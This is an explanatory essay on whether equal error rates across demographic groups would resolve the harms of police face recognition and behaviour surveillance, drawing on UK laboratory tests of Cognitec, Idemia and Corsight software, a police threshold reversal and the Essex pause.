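# Do equal error rates across groups resolve the harms of face and behaviour surveillance?

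## What do face and behaviour surveillance systems do, and what would equal accuracy mean?

Face and behaviour surveillance uses cameras and software to identify people by their faces or to flag their behaviour as suspicious. Police forces use it to look for wanted people, transport operators to watch stations, and universities to monitor exams that students sit at home. British police forces scanned 8.6 million faces live in a single year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, and they make more than 25,000 searches a month against a national database of over 19 million custody photographs.

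Many of these systems make more mistakes about some demographic groups than about others. A common remedy is parity, or equal error rates, so that a Black passer-by who is not on a police list runs the same risk of a false alert as a white one. People disagree about whether parity would resolve the harms, and their disagreement is about what the systems do and which errors to count.

### Four kinds of system

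Face detection is the simplest of these systems. It finds any faces in an image without identifying anyone. It is also the first stage of face recognition. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, describes a live police deployment in which the software has to detect a face before it can measure it.

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing their face with one stored image, and gives a yes-or-no result. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with its owner's, as does a passport gate when it compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Identification doesn't require a claim. The software compares one face with a list of known faces and suggests possible matches. The UK Home Office's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), makes this distinction and classes police use as identification. Each image added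 to the list creates another chance of error, because a passer-by might resemble the stranger in it.

Police in England and Wales use facial recognition in three ways. In retrospective searches, which every force runs, a trained operator submits a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell, receives similar custody photographs and decides whether any match. Operator-initiated recognition lets an officer use a phone to run the search on someone who cannot or will not give a name. A hundred Metropolitan Police officers were trialling it in London in November 2026, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that it permits intrusive scans without consent. Live recognition scans the face of everyone who walks past a camera. The Home Office counted at least 13 forces that had used it by December 2025.

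A behaviour classifier labels movement, posture, gaze or expression, and can do so without identifying anyone. It might label one person as loitering and another as aggressive, or flag a student who keeps looking away from the screen as possibly cheating. The software is trained and tested against labels that somebody recorded as the right answers. Whether a man at a ticket barrier is loitering depends on somebody's view of how long a person may stand about, and where. Face recognition differs because whether he is the man in a custody photograph is a matter of fact, even if nobody present knows it.

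### One alert, from camera to consequence

The High Court in London described the path of a live alert in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), and neither the police nor the campaigners suing them disputed the description.

Before police set up cameras for live facial recognition, officers compile a watchlist of photographs of the people they are looking for, such as suspects, missing persons and people wanted by the courts. The software turns each photograph into a biometric template, a set of numerical values that represent the features of the face. It does the same for every face in the "zone of recognition", the area in which the camera can get a reliable picture. It then compares each new template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold the police set in advance, the system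 raises an alert. If not, it deletes the new template immediately, and the face stays blurred on the operator's screen.

In the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, a correspondent describes a demonstration in which the Metropolitan Police added her photograph to their system and let her walk towards the van. The system gave the match a score of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.64. The officers' handsets bleeped and showed the two pictures before she had seen the warning sign.

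At this stage an alert is only a suggestion. Trained officers compare the two images to decide whether the match is plausible and whether to approach the person. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the reference vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, distinguishes a false alert, which the operator rejects from the images alone, from a confirmed false alert, which is discovered only after officers have engaged with someone. A confirmed false alert therefore means that someone has been stopped, whereas a passer-by may never learn of an alert the operator rejected.

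What happens after an alert varies. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one that led officers to a man whom they questioned briefly and let go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant, so the software had apparently found the right man. Near London Bridge station in February 2024, however, the system mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker and one of the two claimants in the High Court, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Holgate and Farbey, the human check worked to the extent that the officers doubted Thompson was the man they wanted, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

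### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 people from one demographic group walk past a live camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. Suppose also that the system performs as in the College of Policing's worked example, raising an alert for nine in ten people who are on the watchlist and about one in a thousand who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
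| Not on the watchlist | 10 (false positives) | 9,980 (true negatives) | 9,990 |
| Total | 19 | 9,981 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system flags, here 10 out of 9,990, or about 0.1 per cent. The definitions are the same for a behaviour classifier, with "cheating" or "loitering" in place of "on the watchlist".

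Precision, calculated down the column instead of along the row, is the share of flagged people who really have the property, here 9 out of 19, or 47 per cent. More than half of the system's alerts are therefore wrong, even though it wrongly flags only one unlisted passer-by in a thousand. This happens because the base rate, the share of the group that has the property, is only 10 in 10,000, so a tiny error rate among everybody else produces about as many alerts as the wanted people do. If 100 of the 10,000 were on the list and both error rates stayed the same, there would be 90 true alerts and about 10 false ones, and precision would rise to 90 per cent.

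Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the system sorts correctly, is close to useless here. In the table it is 99.89 per cent, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99.90 per cent. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, adds that two groups can have identical accuracy while their false positive and false negative rates differ widely.

Real deployments have base rates at least as low as the one in the table, and usually fewer false alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 40,766 faces and 15 alerts for one December day in the city centre. The force recorded all 15 as true and made one arrest. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives figures for British Transport Police, which scanned over 330,000 faces at London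 stations and got one alert. That alert was false, so precision was zero despite a very low false positive rate.

A register of this kind cannot show the true positive rate, because it does not record the wanted people whom the camera misses. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the only way to measure that rate is to put known people, such as police officers, on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how often the system identifies them.

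### The same quantities in police tests

Police testers use longer names. Their true positive identification rate is the true positive rate, and their false positive identification rate is the false positive rate. The College of Policing also has "true recognition rate" and "false alert rate" for the same pair. (There is one small difference: the College divides false alerts by everyone who passes, the testers by those who are not on the list. With so few listed people in a crowd, this hardly changes the number.)

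A test needs people whose identity is certain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers, some from acting and extras agencies and some from the police cadets, walking repeatedly past the cameras during five real deployments in 2022. The laboratory used the software to compare the video with about 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' own photographs added and once without. It counted a miss when a volunteer whose photograph was on the list passed without the right alert, and a false alert when the software flagged a volunteer whose photograph was not on the list.

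Both rates change with the threshold, and the false alert rate also changes with the length of the watchlist. Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 on Corsight's scale cut the expected false alerts with an 18,000-image watchlist from one in 830 people to one in 20,000, but it also lowered the true positive rate from 94 to 87 per cent. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory expected one false alert in 5,700 people with 18,000 images on the list and one in 57,000 with 1,800. A claim that two groups face equal error rates therefore means little without the threshold and the size of the watchlist.

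It also matters who an error harms. In live recognition, this is usually the passer-by, though a false alert can also place someone on the watchlist at a location where he never was. In retrospective search, a false match puts at risk someone in the custody database whose photograph is among the candidates. It does no direct harm to the unknown person in the CCTV still, as the National Physical Laboratory observed in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

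### What parity requires

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave parity a formal definition under the name of equalised odds. Write Y for the label, with Y = 1 for people who have the property sought and Y = 0 for everyone else. For two groups A and B, parity requires that

P(flag | Y = y, group A) = P(flag | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

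The vertical bar means "given that". The equation requires equal true positive rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. Suppose 5,000 people from another group walk past the camera described in the table, and 50 of them are on the watchlist. Under parity, the system flags 45 of the 50 and about 5 of the other 4,950. Precision would still differ between the groups because their base rates differ.

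Parity doesn't require a system to be accurate. A system that flags everybody or nobody satisfies it, as Hardt and colleagues point out, and so does a perfect system. Parity also doesn't depend on how the software reaches its results, so an auditor can check for it using only each person's group, label and outcome.

Parity compares people who have the same label, Y, and takes that label as given, so it matters what the label means. In live face recognition, Y = 1 means only that a person is on the watchlist, so the man whom officers questioned about court restrictions and let go counts as a true positive. In a behaviour system, Y = 1 might mean that an annotator who watched the recording typed "loitering". If annotators typed it more readily for one group than for another, software that copied them perfectly would still satisfy parity, with a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false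 positive rate of zero for both groups. Hardt and colleagues warned that the measurement of the target might be "unreliable or biased", and that nobody should treat meeting their criterion as conclusive "proof of fairness".

Police testers use a looser standard than exact equality. The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if outcomes are broadly equivalent, and it counts a difference between groups against the system only if the difference is statistically significant and matters to the people affected. Corsight's software met that standard at a threshold of 50 with a list of 1,800 images. The differences in false positive rates between groups were statistically significant at that threshold, but the list was short enough that even the worst-affected group could expect fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people.

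Groups can have unequal numbers of false alerts even when their false positive rates are equal. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight in ten of the Metropolitan Police's false alerts, over some three million scans, involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Calculating a false positive rate from that share would require knowing how many Black people walked past the cameras.

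### The harms in dispute

The harm that most people have in mind is wrongful suspicion, where the system flags someone who lacks the property it is looking for and that person is then stopped, searched or accused, as happened to Thompson. A separate complaint is that the burden is unequal between groups. One group may bear more of the stops because the system errs more often about its members, or because they are more exposed to it, appearing more often as passers-by, as search images or as entries in its database.

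A system can also do harm when it is accurate. It may enforce a contested norm by correctly detecting conduct that some people think the authorities should leave alone. Every such alert rests on a normative assumption, a judgement about what is normal, suspicious or worth policing that somebody made when designing or deploying the system. Some people also object to being watched at all. The claimants in the High Court complained that the police take biometric data from crowds without consent, when the overwhelming majority of people are not suspected of anything. Critics in The Star's report think live recognition undermines the presumption of innocence by treating every passer-by as a potential suspect.

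Defenders of parity hold that wherever such a system is in use, its errors should not fall harder on one group than on another. An overall accuracy figure can hide such a difference, so they want testers to measure and report error rates for each group. They need not think that parity is enough, or that every system should be used.

Critics argue that equal error rates address a system's mistakes but not its purpose. A camera that misidentifies people in every group at the same low rate still scans everyone who passes for people on the same watchlist, and a behaviour classifier with equal error rates still applies the same standard of normal conduct. Some add that certifying such systems as equally accurate could make them easier to defend and expand.

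## How unequal are the errors now, and can they be made equal?

Much of the concern about unequal errors goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested software that classifies faces by gender rather than identifying people. Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted how often each program got a person's gender wrong. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it was as high as 34.7 per cent.

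Guessing gender is a different task from matching faces, so those figures do not measure police searches. A year later, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST, the US standards institute, tested matching in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, running 189 algorithms on some 18 million photographs. False positive rates commonly differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. They were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Miss rates varied far less. Many algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs were one cause. A few of the most accurate identification programs showed no detectable difference between groups, so the gaps were not inevitable.

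*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms in NIST's verification tests have changed but the disparities persist. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that, with the system that performed best in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its article credits research covered by the Federation of American Scientists. The figure compares two narrow groups at the extremes, and a ratio can become enormous when the lower rate is close to zero.

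### The software behind the national database

British police use a program made by Cognitec to search for faces in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the Home Office with the same 401 volunteers who appear in the Corsight video. Of these, 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 white and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory took custody-style photographs of them, photographed them with a smartphone and an ordinary digital camera, and had them take selfies.

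It then built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), so that no group had more potential lookalikes than another. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style picture was in the database and 3,914 searches with that picture removed.

The true positive rate here is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone. Most of the people wrongly returned belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image.

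With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But in that mode it always returns somebody, so every search for someone who is not in the database produces strangers, whatever the person's group. The error rates are equal only trivially, as they would be for a system that flags everybody. Differences between groups appear once the police set a threshold.

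| Threshold | False positive rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women only | True positive rate, white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
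| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found nearly everyone who was in the database, but its false positives fell almost entirely on Asian and Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

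The stricter threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives, and with them the disparity in wrong matches, but the software then missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of the white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of the Black volunteers, and these differences were statistically significant. It missed Black men most often, finding 83 per cent of them.

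The intermediate setting, 0.85, comes closest to parity. True positive rates for the three ethnic groups differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the laboratory judged the differences in false positives not statistically significant. Black women still had a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent, while white women had no false positives.

How unequal the software looks also depends on whether the error rates are compared as a ratio or as a difference. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that at certain settings it produces false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That matches the results at 0.80, where the rates were 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women. The rate for white women probably reflects a single false match in some 800 searches, so one more or one fewer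 would have changed the ratio greatly. At 0.75 the ratio drops to about 12 and at 0.70 to about 5, but the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. Because the ratio is highest at the setting where the fewest people are wrongly matched, the gap in percentage points is a better guide to how many extra people come under suspicion.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

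Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and the following month the council restored the old threshold. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change had reduced the bias, but described forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

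The drop from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many correct matches were lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. Suppose that in 14 of every 100 searches the wanted person was in the database, and that the software found all 14 at both settings. Then the other 42 leads were all strangers, and the higher threshold saved officers pointless checking. If instead most of the 56 searches had found the right person, the higher threshold missed real suspects. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increased the share of people missed by only about one and a half percentage points. But blurred CCTV stills may score much lower than good portraits, and a strict threshold would then miss more people.

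Figures from Scotland suggest that few leads are correct. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2 per cent, across the Police National Database and a separate database of child abuse images. The 14 per cent left after the threshold rose is still seven times that. The comparison is rough, because Scottish officers may search different kinds of images, but it makes it doubtful that the lost 42 per cent would have identified suspects.

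The police have refused to say which threshold they use now, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test gives a clue. It states that the software, at the police's operational setting, returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database. According to the laboratory's figures, that rate is possible only with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or with no threshold, and the false positives are unequal at those settings. The Home Office described the problem as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

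Police inspectorate figures cited by CaraComp offer a second clue. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, or about 24,000 a month, which is close to the Home Office's count for the national database. Of these searches, 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. At the stricter setting only 14 per cent had done so, so police had almost certainly not gone back to it.

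Home Office ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* in December 2025. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

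### Whether human checks make up the difference

Police chiefs defended the return to the old threshold by saying that people, not software, make the decisions. DESIblitz quotes their lead for the national database as saying that the council had not taken the decision lightly, that it had reissued training and guidance, and that existing safeguards protected the public from the bias. After the operator accepts a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must find other evidence. If those checks caught every false match, unequal false positives would waste officers' time but put nobody at risk.

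The laboratory measured only the software, so it did not test this claim. The government asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anybody, and the inspectors published their report in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, they found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

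These findings show that the checks sometimes fail, but not how often. Each failure starts when the software puts the wrong person on a candidate list. If officers mistakenly accept the same fraction of these false matches in every group, the resulting investigations will be as unequal as the software's errors. To reduce that inequality, officers would have to check matches more strictly for the groups that the software confuses most, and officers who do not know about the bias have no reason to do so.

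Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, objected to the reversal on principle. He told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", and that the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. Police would answer that failing to identify suspects also harms people, and the council's lead spoke of protecting the public from people who could cause harm. That argument would be stronger if police had published how many of the lost leads were correct.

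### Other ways to equalise the errors

A single stricter threshold is the crudest remedy. Engineers can also calibrate the scores by working out how likely two photographs are to show the same person, given the score and the group. In the Cognitec results, a score of 0.80 for two photographs of Black women is much weaker evidence of a match than the same score for two photographs of white women, and treating the two scores alike produces much of the inequality.

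The laboratory's results suggest that calibrating a separate threshold for each group would have brought both error rates close to equality without replacing the software. At a threshold of 0.75, white women had a false positive rate of 3.2 per cent and a true positive rate of 98.9 per cent. For Black women, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate from 9.9 to 1.2 per cent, so it must pass 3.2 per cent at some threshold in between. Their true positive rate fell from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent over the same range, so it would also have been close to that of white women.

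Using separate thresholds requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Custody records usually include ethnicity, but a blurred CCTV still does not, so an officer or another program would have to guess. The police would also be openly requiring a different degree of resemblance for each race. And if the software is worse at distinguishing members of one group, no threshold can make its results as accurate as the others', so full parity requires making the better-served group's results worse. The procedure of Hardt and colleagues does this by making some decisions for that group at random, which adds errors until the rates are equal.

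Better training data address the problem nearer its source. A face recognition program learns to produce templates that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. If the training set contains few Black women, the program has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and it gives high similarity scores to photographs of different Black women. Developers can add photographs of the people the program confuses. Equal numbers of photographs do not guarantee equal errors, because the photographs may also differ in lighting or quality, so developers still have to test each group separately.

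### The replacement

The Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia for a national matching service that is due to replace the Cognitec search. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and another database of about 180,000 images. On Idemia's scale, which is unrelated to Cognitec's, the highest score for any stranger was 3,051 and the lowest for any correct match was 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the software made no mistakes in any group. It found everybody who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not.

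This is the most desirable kind of parity because it leaves nobody worse off. It also counters the claim that police must choose between fairness and useful leads, at least when photographs are as good as the laboratory's. Cognitec's scores for strangers overlapped with its scores for correct matches, so moving the threshold to reduce one error increased the other. With Idemia, the two sets of scores were far enough apart for a threshold to separate them.

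Outside that gap, error rates again differ by group. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 2,010, false positive rates were 6.6 per cent for Black volunteers, 6.3 per cent for Asian and 3.5 per cent for white. When it raised the threshold to 7,727, the software found 97.4 per cent of Asian volunteers, 95.2 per cent of white and 92.5 per cent of Black. The rankings are the same as with Cognitec, although the differences are much smaller. The new software is still worse at telling people apart in some groups, and its error rates are equal only while the threshold stays within the gap.

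The police will make that decision. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises that recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and that somebody will monitor fairness in use. But it leaves changes to the national settings, like the council's reversal in 2024, to policing "as a matter of operational policy".

It is unclear whether the new algorithm now runs the national search. The Home Office planned to test it in operation early in 2026 and expected to bring it into service that year. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists Idemia alongside NEC and Cognitec among the main suppliers to UK police, but a company can supply some forces without running the national database. The inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag ethnic minorities, which suggests that the searches they examined still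 ran on Cognitec's software.

### Significance in the laboratory and equality in the field

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". By the laboratory's convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. A real difference can fall short of that threshold if too few people were tested.

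In Idemia's results at 2,010, for example, Black volunteers had nearly twice the false positive rate of white volunteers, but the laboratory recorded the variation between ethnic groups as not significant, with a p-value of 8.8 per cent. Given its published standard errors, the true difference between Black and white people could plausibly be anything from about zero to more than six percentage points. The gap was wider among women, at 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. A direct comparison of those two groups would have been significant at the 5 per cent level, but the laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once, which gave a p-value of 6.8 per cent. Caution is reasonable, because the widest gap picked out after seeing the results is often a fluke. Even so, "not significant" poorly describes a nearly threefold difference that the test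 was only slightly too small to confirm.

The test included nearly 4,000 searches, but its precision is closer to that of a test on a few hundred people. Each volunteer supplied about ten search images, and someone who resembles a stranger in the database tends to do so across their photographs. For Black women at Cognitec's 0.80 threshold, the laboratory reported a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would have been if each search had involved a different woman.

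Even a perfect score on a sample this small does not rule out errors. If the software would confuse 5 per cent of Black women with a lookalike in the database, the 60 Black women who volunteered would include none of them about one time in twenty. Among the 168 white volunteers, an error rate would have to be under 2 per cent to be missed that often, so the test is weakest for the groups of most concern. The clear gap between Idemia's scores makes a hidden error rate as high as 5 per cent unlikely, but those scores come from the same few people.

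A standard that accepts any difference short of statistical significance is also easier to pass when the test is smaller. With 40 volunteers, hardly any gap would be significant, and nearly every system would look equitable. The laboratory kept its group at 401 to retain the power to detect differences. It also declined to apply the stricter cut-offs often used for multiple comparisons, since those would have made real differences easier to miss. A more demanding standard would set the largest gap that the public should tolerate, say half a percentage point, and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

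The police database also holds over a hundred times as many photographs as the laboratory used, and in the Corsight test false alerts rose in proportion to the length of the list. If Cognitec's false positives grew in the same way, the rate for white people at 0.80 would rise from 0.04 per cent to about 4 per cent, and most searches for Black people who were not in the database would return a stranger. For Idemia, the closest stranger among 19 million would very probably score above 3,051, which would narrow the gap between the scores of strangers and correct matches and might close it.

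The balance of the database also matters. The laboratory gave each of its six groups an equal share, but in the arrest figures it cites, white men make up 69 per cent of the people in those groups and Black women 1 per cent. If custody photographs have a similar mix to arrests, white men have far more potential lookalikes in the real database than they had in the test. In that case, the hundredfold ratio would probably shrink, even as false matches became more common for everyone. The laboratory also found that which groups appear on candidate lists depends partly on whose images the police search for.

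Image quality could change the results in either direction. The volunteers' faces were in focus, fully visible and about 200 pixels from eye to eye, but inspectors found police uploading blurred images and images with several faces. The laboratory warned that poorer images can shift the scores and may require a different threshold. The scores may not shift equally for every group.

Measuring error rates in the field would require recording each search, the ethnicity of the people it returned and, eventually, whether any of them was the right person. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, complains that police are not logging their retrospective searches. The Information Commissioner's Office has since audited forces and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, told them to keep clearer records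 and check that their systems are accurate and fair. Even with complete records, error rates could not be fully measured, because in many cases nobody ever establishes who the person in the CCTV still was.

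## Which error rates should be equal?

The widest gaps between groups in police face recognition have been in false matches, but the dispute in Essex was about correct ones. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition in August 2025. The public found out in March 2026, when Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported on a Cambridge University study of the force's cameras. The researchers found that the system was significantly better at recognising people on the watchlist if they were Black. It is not obvious who, if anyone, this difference wrongs.

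### The pause in Essex

The force has explained the pause in two ways. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), the force's own review, describes three false alerts in nine days. On 18 August the watchlist photograph was so small that the system should have rejected it. On 23 August the match scored 55.19, barely above the threshold of 55. On 26 August the system matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46, far above any threshold the force was considering. Deployments stopped that day. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a public account of the testing, gives the Cambridge study as the reason for the pause and leaves out the three alerts.

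In the study, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women, and its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

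False alerts were rare, at six in 2,251 observations, but four of the six involved Black participants, who accounted for only 24 per cent of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers, who thought this was unlikely to be chance but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the six errors were independent, at least four would involve Black participants by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But the errors may not have been independent. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, three people caused all seven false alerts at this threshold.

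Essex Police nevertheless maintains that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is too strong a reading of the Cambridge result. The campaign group Liberty (2026) erred in the other direction when it responded to the pause by warning that people would "continue to be wrongly identified", although the firmer finding was about correct identifications.

Both studies found that the system recognised Black people more often than white people, although the force also presents them as disagreeing on this because the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. In the laboratory's test, the system found 90.8 per cent of Black volunteers and 87.6 per cent of white volunteers. The gap was wider among men, at 94.3 and 86.5 per cent. The laboratory's joint test of all six groups gave a p-value of 15 per cent, but a direct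 comparison of Black and white men, using its published standard errors, would have been significant even after correcting for the fifteen possible pairs of groups. Some of the difference may be due to the setting, because more Black volunteers attended on the day when recognition rates were highest.

The Cambridge gap is larger partly because that system found only half of its targets, so many people's scores lay close to the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift in scores that produces a three-point gap when a system finds 90% of its targets would produce a gap of about seven points when it finds 50%.

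Essex's independent Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force not to ignore either study, and to ask both teams why their results differed. According to its minutes, Corsight, the supplier, had by then made adjustments "to reduce the rate of TPIR", the police testers' name for the true positive rate. Taken literally, this means Corsight made the system worse at finding people, but it may be loose wording for narrowing the gap, which is how the force describes the change. Both sets of tests were probably done before the adjustments, so they do not show whether the change worked.

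Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures for the first 22 deployments, in which the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts. Those figures, like any record of alerts, cannot show whether the gap in correct matches has closed. The force checked its earlier alerts, interventions and arrests and reported no disparity between groups, but it told the Data Ethics Committee (2025) that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed.

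### Who loses when the system finds one group more often

Whether an error helps or harms someone depends on how people use the system. An article in The Conversation contrasts a search for a fugitive, in which a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, with a passport check, in which a false match lets an impostor through. Whether a correct match helps or harms someone also depends on the use. Suppose 100 Black people and 100 white people on a watchlist walk past a camera, and the system recognises 55 of the Black people and 45 of the white people.

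If a match is a burden, the system has treated Black people worse. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, took this view when he told Wilding and Booth that the system was more likely to identify an offender passing the cameras if they were Black. The burden also falls on suspects, because some are on watchlists and a correct match can lead to the arrest of someone whom a court later acquits. A white suspect with the same evidence against him is more likely to pass the cameras without being identified.

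If people get only what they deserve after a match, it is less clear that they have a complaint. In the debate over the death penalty, Ernest van den Haag held that a guilty person's punishment is no less deserved because other guilty people escape. Stephen Nathanson replied that justice also requires treating equally guilty people alike, so punishing some of them on arbitrary grounds is unjust. On van den Haag's view, the Essex gap mainly wrongs the victims of white offenders who go unrecognised. On Nathanson's view, the extra Black people whom the police arrest have a complaint even if they are all guilty.

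Watchlists also include missing people, and a match protects them. Missing white people whom the system fails to recognise lose that protection, as do missing women, since the Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised women less often than men. According to the Data Ethics Committee's minutes, the police also handle these matches differently. Officers in uniform approach someone wanted for a serious crime, but they approach a missing person discreetly.

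A single true positive rate for the whole watchlist therefore combines matches that lead to arrests with matches that lead to rescues. It may also overstate how well the system finds missing people, because relatives and friends supply some of the photographs of missing people, whereas the National Physical Laboratory used custody-style portraits for its watchlist.

The choice of remedy also depends on the purpose of the search. If the only concern is an unequal burden, a police force could equalise the rates by recognising fewer Black people. That would be perverse in a search for missing people, because it would help nobody and leave some Black missing people unfound. Anyone who thinks wanted people deserve arrest would also prefer to raise the lower rate.

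### Narrowing one gap can widen another

The obvious way to find more people is to lower the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's results show what this would do with a watchlist of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | True positive rate, Black men | White men | Black women | White women | False positive rate, Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 87% | 80% | 81% | 83% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
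| 60 | 92% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 5.02% | 0.00% |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrows the gap in true positive rates between Black and white men from eight points to five. But it also multiplies the false positive rate for Black women by six, while the rate for white women stays at zero.

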